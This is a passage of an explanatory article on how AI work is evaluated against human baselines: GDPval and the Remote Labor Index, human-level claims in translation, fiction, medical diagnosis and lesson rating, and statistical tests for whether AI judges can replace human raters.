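Correcting 84.9% upwards would still require evidence about why some graders preferred the professional's work. GDPval's graders wrote detailed explanations that could provide it. Patwardhan and colleagues used them to find out why models lost. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Researchers could also use the explanations to compare two experts who reached opposite verdicts on the same work.

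### The Remote Labor Index

GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% on GDPval at a time when the top score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%, from Claude Opus 4.6. In both tests, experts judge whether an AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. The average project took 29 hours and cost the client about $600. Because judges must be able to see or hear the result, most projects are multimedia work such as product animation, music arrangement or interior design.

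The original study used three judges for each project and told them to take the perspective of a reasonable client. Judges have little to disagree about when an AI does these tasks badly. If each judge had been wrong 18% of the time, as in the simple model of GDPval, an AI that never produced acceptable work would still have scored 18% with one judge and about 8% with a majority of three. The top score was 4%, so the judges must have wrongly approved work less often than the model implies.

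High percentage agreement would mean little on this test, because two judges who each approved 4% of projects at random would agree 92% of the time. If AI systems produce work closer to the freelancers', the judges' decisions will become harder and they will probably disagree more.

The gap between the two tests therefore has more to do with the tasks than with the graders. Brand and Burnham attribute the low scores to the length of the projects and to AI's general weakness with images, video and sound. The test setup may also have held the models back, since some ran on a Linux desktop, where popular programs such as Photoshop don't work, and the first evaluations allowed only an hour per project. After the organizers extended the time limit and installed more software, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%.

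### What does "wins or ties" support?

On GDPval's well-specified computer tasks from 44 occupations, graders judged GPT-5.5's work to be at least as good as one experienced professional's in about 85% of comparisons. This is a major achievement, especially since the tasks take experts a day of work on average. But it doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 is better than 85% of professionals or could do 85% of their jobs.

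GDPval tasks are more clearly defined than most office work. Each request contains all the necessary information or files, apart from what the AI can look up online, and the AI submits its work once, without asking questions or receiving feedback. A lawyer, by contrast, may have to work out what the client wants and search years of correspondence for the relevant documents. Graders considered 89% of the public tasks well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. In the main study, models also did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and worse as tasks got longer.

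Web access causes a smaller distortion. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of tasks are set at a time that has since passed, such as analyzing the energy market in the first half of 2025. A newer model may be able to look up what happened, which the professional could not.

A more serious uncertainty is whether graders judge the work as a paying client would. A client who pays for a memo cares whether the advice is sound, but a grader comparing two memos may be swayed by layout. Brand and Burnham say little is known about what GDPval does to make experts judge as a customer would. Presentation affected the results. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher than GPT-5, although Claude excelled at layout and formatting while GPT-5 excelled at accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files for formatting problems and other errors, its win rate rose by five percentage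 points. Good formatting is part of professional work, so rewarding it isn't necessarily a flaw, but a higher score may not mean better analysis.

The score also says nothing directly about how much time AI saves, because somebody has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time for a professional who tries the AI once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

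On GDPval's public tasks, professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the AI's work. GPT-5 produced the work 90 times faster than a professional, but its win rate was 39%. When the time to review its work and redo the tasks it lost is included, the whole process was only 1.12 times faster than a professional working alone. If the win rate were 84.9% and nothing else changed, the process would be about 2.3 times faster, and reviewing would take up more than 60% of the total time.

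This fits Brand and Burnham's conclusion that high scores would shift professionals towards delegating and checking work, and would not by themselves mean that AI could replace them. But the formula assumes that the reviewer can tell when the AI's work is good enough. Two GDPval graders often disagreed after more than an hour with the same files, so some reviewers would redo good work or send out bad work. The estimate also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge.

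### GDPval-AA and the missing human baseline

Human grading is expensive, so Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, runs its own version of the public tasks, called GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains the method. Two models complete the same task, and one of three AI judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, compares their work without knowing which model produced which. The company converts the results into Elo ratings, a system familiar from chess in which only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins, counting ties as half, is

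1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with a rating of 1866. The next two models had ratings of 1857 and 1856, well within the margin of error of about 26 points. The benchmark fixes its scale by rating DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, so Claude Opus 5.5 would be expected to win about 82% of comparisons with that model.

These ratings are useful for choosing between models, because every model uses the same software tools and the company can add new models quickly. But they can't show whether any model matches a professional, because the AI judges only compare models with each other. If every model's work became much better or much worse by the same amount, the differences between their ratings could stay the same. Readers can't convert a rating into a GDPval score for the same reason.

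An earlier version came closer to such a comparison. From June 2026, Artificial Analysis set human experts' rating at 1000, so a rating of 1400 implied that a model would win about 91% of comparisons with a professional. That figure still depended on AI judges, whose preferences may differ from those of experts. In September, the company replaced the human reference point with the DeepSeek model. The order of the models stayed largely the same, but the ratings shifted, so the professionals' rating of 1000 no longer applies.

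## Do claims of human-level performance survive a change of raters?

GDPval compares an AI's work with that of one experienced professional, but other studies base claims of "human-level" performance on comparisons with students, crowd workers or leading experts. The studies also differ in who judges the work. Researchers have re-examined such claims in translation, creative writing, medicine and education, sometimes with new raters and sometimes with different materials, baselines or statistics.

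### What "human-level" and "superhuman" mean

A human-level memo might be as good as one by an average person, a typical lawyer, the best lawyer in the field, or a panel of lawyers working together. These standards can be far apart. Suppose the quality of lawyers' memos on a question follows a bell curve with an average of 6 out of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 point. An AI memo with a quality of 7 would beat a randomly chosen lawyer's memo 84% of the time, but would beat the best of 20 lawyers' memos only about 3% of the time.

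"Superhuman" should mean better than the best people. In chess this is easy to check, because the rules decide who wins. Checking it for a memo requires a scale with room above the best human work and raters who can recognize something better. If the best lawyer's memo scores 10 out of 10, a better one can't score higher. An AI might also find a sound argument that nobody on the panel has seen, and the panel might mark it as a mistake. Later evidence sometimes solves this problem, as when weeks of tests show that an AI's early guess at a diagnosis was better than the doctors'.

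*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) examines earlier claims that AI systems outperform people on language tests. It contrasts the chess computer Deep Blue, which played the world champion Garry Kasparov, with language research, where the "human baseline" was often a vague estimate. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, the best systems beat the human baseline on six. But the systems took the full tests, while people answered only a sample of the questions, as small as 3% for one task. On another task, the people whose answers set the baseline earned $3.60 an hour.

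The human score was also calculated differently on different tests. For the first version of SQuAD, a reading test, researchers compared one person's answers with other people's. For the second version, they used a majority vote of about five people. The best systems beat the human score by 8.3 points on the first version and 4.1 on the second. One person is usually easier to beat than a majority, though the tests differ in other ways too.

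Some of the answer keys were also wrong. One question asked what affects the motion of an object, and the key listed "Mass of the object" as correct but "The object's mass" as incorrect. A system can get full marks on that question only by repeating the mistake, which it might do if it has learned the quirks of similar questions in training. Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence either that systems had superhuman language ability or that people were still better.

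### Translation

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had matched human translators on Chinese news articles. Later that year, Läubli and colleagues and Toral and colleagues retested the claim with professional translators, who could see whole documents, and found that the human translations were better. Both the raters and the materials had changed from the first test. Seeing the whole document matters because a translated sentence may look correct on its own but refer to a company by a different name from the sentence before. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues found that the ranking of translation systems also changed when experts marked individual errors.

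Translation systems have improved since then, and a newer comparison is less favourable to people. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) took English texts from the 2024 round of the field's main annual competition, run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). They compared eight Russian translations of each text, one by a person and seven by the top-rated systems. Thirteen hired professional translators rated the translations with no time limit. The team also collected ratings from in-house staff at Yandex, a Russian technology company, who were native Russian speakers with good English but did not need a translation background.

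The table compares these ratings with WMT's own ratings of the same passages. The overall score is out of 100. The error score counts a major error as five minor ones.

| Raters | Median time per translated passage | Errors marked per passage | Human translation's rank by overall score | Human translation's rank by error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 3rd | 1st |
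| Yandex's in-house staff | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 3rd | 4th |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1st | 3rd |

WMT's raters ranked the human translation first for avoiding errors but third overall, while the professionals ranked it third for avoiding errors but first overall. The professionals' overall score gave equal weight to accuracy and fluency. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may have overtaken the human translator in accuracy but still write less fluently.

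The professionals gave the human translation 83.94 and the best system, Dubformer, 83.87, which is effectively a tie. Dubformer's error score was clearly better, at 8.21 compared with 9.38 for the human translation. So a claim of parity holds for this system on these texts, but whether Dubformer was ahead depends on how much fluency matters to the reader.

It is less clear why the three groups differed. The in-house staff used almost the same procedure as WMT's raters and marked five times as many errors, which Popov and colleagues take as evidence that the choice of raters may matter more than the procedure. But the in-house staff also spent four times as long on each passage and had extra examples of errors in their instructions. The extra errors they marked may not all be real, either, since a strict rater may count a matter of taste as a mistake. Most of the researchers work for Yandex,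 whose system was among the seven, but the professionals ranked it only fifth overall, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

The competition is becoming less suitable for testing human parity. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) has the subtitle "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". For 2026, the organizers planned to have people evaluate every system contrastively, according to the announcement (WMT, 2026). But the 2026 reference translations are machine translations that people have corrected or software has selected, according to the instructions for a companion task (WMT, 2026), so they can't serve as an independent human baseline. Like the ratings in GDPval-AA, the results can show which system is best, but not whether it is better than a translator.

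### Creative writing

Unlike a translation, a short story has no source it must match. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes to imitate award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task with the same instructions and sample passages. In a second condition, the researchers trained GPT-4o further (fine-tuned it) on each author's complete works before it did the task.

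Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they chose the one closer to the author's style. Three of the trained writers and about 20 of 516 college-educated general readers judged each pair. The writers never judged their own work.

The odds ratios in the table compare the odds of choosing the AI's passage with the odds of choosing the human's, so a value above 1 favours the AI. Kappa measures agreement within each group.

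| | Trained writers: odds ratio | Trained writers: kappa | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with instructions only, quality | 0.13 | 0.41 | 1.82 | 0.08 |
| AI with instructions only, style | 0.16 | 0.58 | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 1.87 | 0.67 | 5.42 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 8.16 | 0.54 | 16.65 | 0.26 |

These odds ratios make the raters' preferences look stronger than they were. An odds ratio of 8.16 means that trained writers chose the AI's passage about 74% of the time, and 1.87 means 58%.

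When the AI had only instructions, trained writers strongly preferred the human passages for quality, and general readers preferred the AI's. The two panels' average ratings were about equally reliable, even though the general readers' kappa was only 0.08, because there were many more general readers. For two-way choices, kappa is roughly the reliability of a single reader. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives a reliability of about 0.68 for the average of three trained writers and 0.62 for the average of 19 general readers. The panels therefore probably disagreed because they valued different things, not because the general readers' preference was just noise.

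The reasons that readers gave support this. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed how the 28 writers and 131 general readers explained their choices. General readers mostly praised flow, clarity and emotional impact, often because a passage was "easier to follow". The writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. Both groups were asked which passage was better written, but they had different ideas of good writing.

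Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' verdict, so both groups preferred the fine-tuned models' passages to the human-written ones. One possible reason is that the new passages no longer sounded like AI. Detection software flagged 97% of the passages from models given only instructions, but 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers tended to like a passage less when the software rated it more likely to be AI-written, and clichés explained about 16% of this effect. Even when a study hides who wrote each passage, it is hard to tell whether the writers disliked the clichés themselves or recognized AI writing and marked it down.

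Raters' beliefs about who wrote a text can affect their ratings. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University asked 1,682 people to rate six short stories. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that people liked the AI's stories more, especially when they wrongly believed that a person had written them.

The baseline also limits what the fine-tuning result means. The AI beat talented early-career writers at imitating famous authors in short passages. The study didn't compare it with the famous authors' own work, and it used only one fine-tuned AI passage for each of 30 authors. The early-career writers also supplied the expert judgements, so the study can't show whether established novelists or editors would agree with them.

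Even people who notice the same quality may disagree about whether it is good. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers found the AI's story more enjoyable in 67% of comparisons with a human one. When they thought the AI's story was the kitschier of the two, only 29% of those who defined kitsch as bad art preferred it, compared with 80% of those who associated kitsch with fluency. Ratings also changed substantially when 115 readers reflected on AI stories in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (Sathya, Huang and Cheng, 2026), as did the readers' agreement with each other.

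### Medical reasoning

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, December 2024) reported that OpenAI's o1 models had shown "superhuman" ability in every experiment. *Science* published a later version in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). That version no longer uses "superhuman" in its title or abstract, and instead reports that the model outperformed physician baselines.

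Physicians graded the model's answers in six tasks. A further experiment compared its probability estimates with reference values and needed no graders.

| Task | Graders' agreement | Kappa | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose difficult published cases | 84% | 0.66 | Physicians in an earlier study |
| Choose the next test in those cases | 87% | 0.26 | None |
| Write up the reasoning in 20 teaching cases | 99% | 0.89 | Physicians in an earlier study |
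| Decide how to manage five cases | — | 0.71 | Physicians in an earlier trial |
| Diagnose six unpublished cases | — | 0.42 | Physicians in an earlier trial |
| Diagnose 76 emergency patients | 54% | 0.51 | Two physicians with the same records |

The kappa of 0.26 is low partly because nearly all the model's test plans received the top mark. The 0.89 also needs careful interpretation, since 78 of the 80 write-ups got a perfect score and only two tested whether the graders could recognize weaker work. Attending physicians, who are fully qualified, got perfect scores on 28 of 80. The model was clearly better at meeting the scale's requirements, but its scores were too close to the maximum to measure how much better.

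The largest gap was in managing the five cases, where the median score was 89% for the model and 34% for physicians using ordinary resources. The physicians' scores came from *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial of 92 physicians that began in 2023. Different people graded the two sets of answers, so more lenient grading of the model's answers could explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all 55 points.

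The rubric may explain more of the gap. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that it rewards long lists. One question about unexplained weight loss awards 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary tests, so a physician who orders only the most useful tests will score lower than a model that names everything. This objection is serious because unnecessary tests cost money and can harm patients. But allenlimd did not regrade the answers with penalties, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain.

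allenlimd also points out that the model had no statistically significant lead on the six unpublished cases. This is weaker evidence against the model. It scored 20 points higher than physicians with ordinary resources, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 41 points. The study was too small to tell a large advantage from none.

The emergency experiment is the fairest comparison. Two internal medicine physicians and the models received the same written records from three stages of each patient's visit, and suggested up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians scored every list without being told its source. The table shows how often a list contained the right diagnosis or a very close one.

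| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, o1 succeeded in 9 more cases than the first physician and 13 more than the second. By the time they were admitted, it led the first physician by only 2 cases. Allenlimd's objection to long lists matters much less here because lists were limited to five diagnoses.

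The graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists and settled their differences by discussion. This disagreement probably doesn't explain o1's lead, because both graders scored everyone's lists and random errors would tend to shrink the gap. A preference for AI answers could create a false lead if the graders could recognize them.

To hide the source, the researchers removed differences in format and spelled out abbreviations, then asked the graders to guess who wrote each list. Brodeur and colleagues say the blinding worked. One grader answered "Can't tell" for 83.6% of lists and identified the source correctly for 15.2%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, this grader guessed on 16.4% and was right about 93% of the time. The other guessed on 5.6% and was right slightly more than half the time. So most lists were anonymous to both graders, but one could apparently recognize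 about one in seven.

The graders were also members of the research team. According to the 2024 version, they had already reviewed each patient's full record, including follow-up visits, to decide the final diagnosis. This gave them better evidence than anyone had on the day, so they could recognize a diagnosis that both physicians had missed. But no independent panel has checked their decisions.

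The claim of superhuman performance has therefore narrowed, though not because new raters disagreed. The results barely changed between the two versions. They support the claim that o1 diagnosed patients from early written records more often than two qualified physicians did, which is impressive for a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. They don't show that it was better than the best diagnosticians, or than emergency doctors who could examine the patient. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey praised the paper but objected to a press release that described the task as making "emergency room decisions", when it was to offer a second opinion on the diagnosis.

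### Rating school lessons

A claim of human-level performance can also change when researchers analyse the same raters' scores differently. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) studied AI systems that rate the quality of mathematics teaching in US primary schools. The human baseline came from 63 unusually well-prepared raters, who had a background in mathematics, had passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to keep their standards consistent. They still agreed poorly. For the quality of a teacher's explanations, the correlation between two raters was just 0.27.

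Hardy trained a set of models on lesson transcripts and the experts' ratings. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with those of a randomly chosen expert for explanations, and their correlation exceeded the human figure on all 13 criteria, which made the models "super-human" by this standard measure.

A correlation of 0.46 is high for such noisy ratings, since the ceiling with a single expert is only about 0.52. Correcting for the noise suggests a correlation of about 0.89 with the true scores, but the correction doesn't account for biases that the experts share.

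Hardy therefore asked how much of the variation in ratings came from lasting differences between teachers, rather than differences between lessons, raters or parts of a lesson. If ratings measure a teacher's skill, they should be partly consistent from one lesson to the next. Lasting differences between teachers accounted for 15% of the variation in the experts' ratings of explanations and none of the variation in the models' ratings. Hardy concludes that the models had probably learned speech patterns that are common in highly rated lessons but aren't specific to good explanations. Uehara's formula for scoring speech had a similar problem.

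The models did not fail on every criterion. For imprecise mathematical language, the share was 15% for the models and 9% for the experts. Hardy also estimates that, on some criteria, a school administrator who watched two lessons with the models' help could rate teaching as dependably as two administrators who watched five lessons each. But on one criterion, every model was biased against Black teachers. Hardy advises schools not to use the models yet, even with a person checking the results.

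The study also tested GPT models that another team had prompted in 2023 without training them on the ratings. The models' scores correlated with the experts' at between 0.04 and 0.12, and adding them to a human's scores would have made the ratings less reliable. These models are too old for the results to be strong evidence about current ones.

The superhuman claim narrowed to a few criteria because Hardy asked for more than agreement with a single expert.

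### What a human baseline should include

Readers can judge a claim of human-level performance only if the researchers describe the humans, and many don't. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed reports on 101 tests of AI models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people tested. A model might outperform people who had ten seconds per image but not people who had ten minutes.

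*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, recommends that developers who use a human baseline publish the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. Developers should also describe the test conditions, such as which resources participants could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI's. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or impractical. Tedeschi and colleagues would add the participants' pay and training, how the researchers combined their answers, and each person's individual answers. The individual answers would let readers compare the AI with the average participant, the best one or a majority vote.

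These requirements suit exams, where people answer the same questions as the AI. For open-ended work, researchers should also report who judged the results, whether the judges could tell which work was the AI's, and whether they had helped produce the human work.

The number of people whose work forms the baseline matters as much as the number of raters. Suppose the law firm compares an AI's memos with those of one lawyer, and lawyers' average quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 point. That lawyer could easily be a point better or worse than a typical colleague. With a hundred raters, the firm could measure the difference between the AI and this lawyer very precisely, but it still wouldn't know how the lawyer compares with others. If the firm used memos by 16 randomly chosen lawyers, the standard error of the baseline would fall to a quarter of a point.

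## Can AI judges stand in for humans who disagree?

Human judgement is expensive (a single GDPval comparison took an expert more than an hour), so many evaluators use an AI judge instead. They usually justify this by showing that the judge agrees with people about as closely as people agree with each other. But the standard method for comparing these two levels of agreement favours the judge, especially on items that people disagree about.

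### Setting up and checking a judge

An evaluator sets up a judge by writing a prompt. For the law firm, the prompt would contain the client's question, the memo, the marking instructions and the required form of the verdict, such as a score out of 10, a choice between two memos, or a yes or no for each criterion in a rubric. The evaluator might also include a few memos that lawyers have already scored, or ask the model to reason step by step before answering. The same model can give different verdicts on the same memo, so some evaluators run it several times and average the scores. Others combine several models or prompts into an ensemble.

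To check the judge, the firm asks several lawyers to score a sample of memos and pools their scores into one label per memo. It then measures the judge's agreement with the pooled labels and compares this figure with the lawyers' agreement with each other.

*RouterWorld* (2026), a study of software that chooses which language model should answer a request, follows this method. Six experts labelled 150 outputs, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.84. The judge's kappa with their majority vote was also 0.84, and *RouterWorld* concludes that the judge has "human-level reliability".

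These two figures aren't comparable because, as in essay scoring, some of the raters' errors cancel out in a pooled label. Suppose each of the firm's six lawyers has a reliability of 0.50, so any two of them correlate at about 0.50. A seventh, equally reliable lawyer will correlate at 0.65 with the average of the six. An AI judge that did only as well as this lawyer would also correlate at 0.65, and if the firm compared that with the 0.50 between two lawyers, it would wrongly conclude that the judge was better than its lawyers.

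The fair comparison is between an AI judge and a human rater, each scored against the other humans. If the firm compared each of its six lawyers with the average of the other five, they would also correlate at about 0.65. For *RouterWorld*, the same formula suggests that one expert would reach about 0.90 against the other five, so a judge at 0.84 is probably slightly worse than a typical expert. This estimate is rough because the formula is for correlations with an average, not for kappa with a majority vote.

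Another fair method is to treat the judge as one more rater and compare it with each person separately, without pooling the human ratings. *DialFork* (2026), a test of AI systems that handle tasks such as hotel bookings, does this. On a quality rating, the judge's alpha with individual people was 0.70, compared with 0.48 between people. The researchers had chosen the judge using different tasks, so they weren't testing it on the same data they used to select it. But only 25 conversations had several human raters, and the paper claims only that the judge was within the range of human agreement.

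The choice of human reference can change the result even more. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge whose agreement was 0.83 when it only had to match any one expert, but 0.51 when it was compared with the majority. The first standard gets easier to meet as experts disagree more, because more verdicts will match at least one of them. Narayanan found with SummEval that even when ratings are pooled into one label, the same judge can look good or useless depending on the panel of raters.

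### Grouping items by consensus

An overall agreement score can also hide large differences between clear and disputed items. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method of grouping items by how closely people agreed and measuring the judge separately in each group, which the same team later applied to chest X-rays. In one of the paper's datasets, five people decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for the people and for a judge based on Claude 3 Sonnet.

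| Items | Share of items | Agreement between people | Judge's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the judge seemed to match people, but it did worse than they did on the items they all agreed on, and better only on disputed ones. Elangovan and colleagues also showed with simulated data that a program choosing labels at random can seem to do as well as people if enough items are disputed. This can happen because when two people give different labels, a third label can't agree with them any less than they agree with each other.

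He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, examined whether a judge's lead on disputed items is real. They reanalysed three software engineering tests, using the judge that each original study had found best. Raters had scored short descriptions of code, commit messages (programmers' notes describing a change they have made), and the readability of code.

| | Code summaries | Commit messages | Code readability |
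|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,163 | 400 | 124 |
| Ratings per item | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| AI judge | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4 | Mistral Large |
| Partly disputed items | 33–60% | 29–47% | 45% |
| Heavily disputed items | 3–12% | 45–50% | 7% |
| Meaning of "heavily disputed" | All three scores differ | Scores differ by at least two points | Fewer than three raters match the median |

The ranges cover different qualities, such as whether a commit message explains what changed and why. The shares aren't comparable between tests, because the definitions differ and a group of six is more likely than a group of three to include someone with an unusual opinion. But for every quality, raters disagreed at least partly on more than a third of the items.

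He and colleagues then compared each judge with a held-out rater. Across all items, the judge scored lower than the rater in all nine comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.30. The smallest gap was for whether a commit message explained why the change was made. GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.75, compared with 0.78 for a held-out rater. GPT-4 looks better than the raters only when its score is compared with their agreement with each other, which was 0.69.

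For some qualities, the AI judges seemed to do better than people on the heavily disputed items. The table shows two examples: whether a code summary covers the important content and whether a commit message explains the reason for a change.

| Heavily disputed items | Summary content, Java | Summary content, Python | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.40 |
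| Held-out rater against the rest | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.57 |
| Judge against the pooled label | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

For commit messages, most of GPT-4's lead disappears when the comparison uses a held-out rater, and the remaining lead of 0.06 is not statistically significant. For code summaries, GPT-4-turbo still leads by 0.43.

### Choosing items because people disagreed

The remaining lead could come from the way the researchers selected the items. Suppose a memo deserves a 7, and two lawyers give it a 7 but a third misreads a clause and gives it a 3. That mistake puts the memo in the disputed group, and then counts against the lawyer when the firm measures agreement within the group. The judge may misread just as many memos, but its mistakes don't affect which memos enter the group, so the group contains a larger share of the lawyers' mistakes than of the judge's.

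He and colleagues used two controls for this. Each commit message had six raters, so they used three to sort the messages into groups and the other three to measure agreement, then averaged the results over all 20 ways of dividing the raters. GPT-4's lead fell to 0.03.

Each code summary had only three ratings, so the researchers treated one of them as the judge's score and called a summary disputed if the other two differed. This human judge also seemed to beat the raters, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. Against the same two ratings on the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30, a smaller apparent advantage than an ordinary rater gets from the method alone.

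The same effect makes the judge look worse by comparison on undisputed items. If a message enters the group only when all six raters agree, their agreement within it is perfect by definition. When He and colleagues held out one rater and used only the other five to define the group, the held-out rater's agreement fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for what had changed and to 0.76 for why. GPT-4 was still significantly worse, but the selection had caused part of the gap. The 1.00 in the table from *Beyond correlation* has the same problem.

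AI judges don't always do badly on disputed items. When judging whether disputed commit messages explained the reason for a change, GPT-4 was about as close to the panel as one person was, which might be good enough for an evaluator who would otherwise hire one person. It did worse at judging whether the messages described what had changed, where its agreement was 0.15, compared with 0.34 for a held-out rater. Even when an AI judge scores higher than a human rater on disputed items, that alone isn't evidence of superhuman judgement.

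He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine verdicts from several AI agents. None of them beat the original judges in more than four of the nine comparisons. This may understate what newer models can do, because the study reused the original prompts word for word. Alpha is also lower for a judge that ranks items correctly but is consistently stricter than people, and a few scored examples in the prompt might correct that strictness. On readability, the multi-agent system CodeVisionary reached 0.52, compared with 0.40 for a held-out rater, and its lead was significant in one of the study's checks.

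For evaluators who need a single number, the study proposes Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). It uses the average distance between scores on each item:

HCA = Σ w(R − J) / Σ w(R − H)

H is the distance between two raters, J is the distance between the judge and a rater, and R is the distance between a rater and a program that draws scores at random with the raters' overall frequencies. The weight w is R − H, or zero if that is negative, so an item counts for more when raters are much closer to each other than to random scores, and for nothing when they are no closer. A judge scores 0 if it is no better than random and 1 if it is as close to the raters as they are to each other. GPT-4 scored 0.87 on the reasons for changes and 0.75 on what had changed.

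### The Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a yes-or-no test of whether the judge is good enough for the firm to use, which a fair comparison alone doesn't establish. The test requires at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out each rater in turn. For every item, it checks whether the judge or the held-out rater is closer to the remaining raters. Let a be the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and h the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both. The hypotheses are

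H₀: a ≤ h − ε

H₁: a > h − ε

ε is an allowance for the lower cost of AI. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for other trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. They run a t-test for each rater and correct for having run several. The judge "wins" against a rater if the test rejects H₀, and passes overall if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge is closer on 20 of 100 memos, the held-out lawyer is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. Then a is 0.75 and h is 0.80. With an ε of 0.2, a is significantly above the threshold of 0.60 (p = 0.014), so the judge wins even though the lawyer did slightly better. With an ε of 0.1, the threshold is 0.70 and the judge doesn't win (p = 0.23). A pass therefore means the judge is not much worse than a person, given its price.

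The researchers tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With a simple prompt, nearly all the models passed on four datasets, but none passed on SummEval or MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets with some form of prompting. Adding four scored examples to the prompt helped almost every model, while step-by-step reasoning made results worse in 45% of cases. Success also depended on the quality being judged. On images of skin lesions, every model passed on features involving colour but struggled with features involving shape.

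The results are sensitive to ε. Above 0.3, almost every model passed on almost every dataset, and below 0.05, almost every model failed. Making the allowance largest for experts is also debatable. They cost the most, but evaluators often hire them for work where mistakes are serious, and the firm might reasonably want a smaller allowance for legal advice than for restaurant reviews.

The test requires the same raters to label every item, which large projects rarely manage. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. Their version draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much alpha falls. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. The judge passes if the fall is reliably smaller than

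0.1 × (1 − α)

where α is the agreement between people. If that is 0.60, the judge may lower it by up to 0.04.

In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each judge used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. Every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but on a set about loneliness, even the best judge reduced agreement from 0.90 among humans to 0.61. One set of images had known correct labels, so the test could be checked directly. On that set, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

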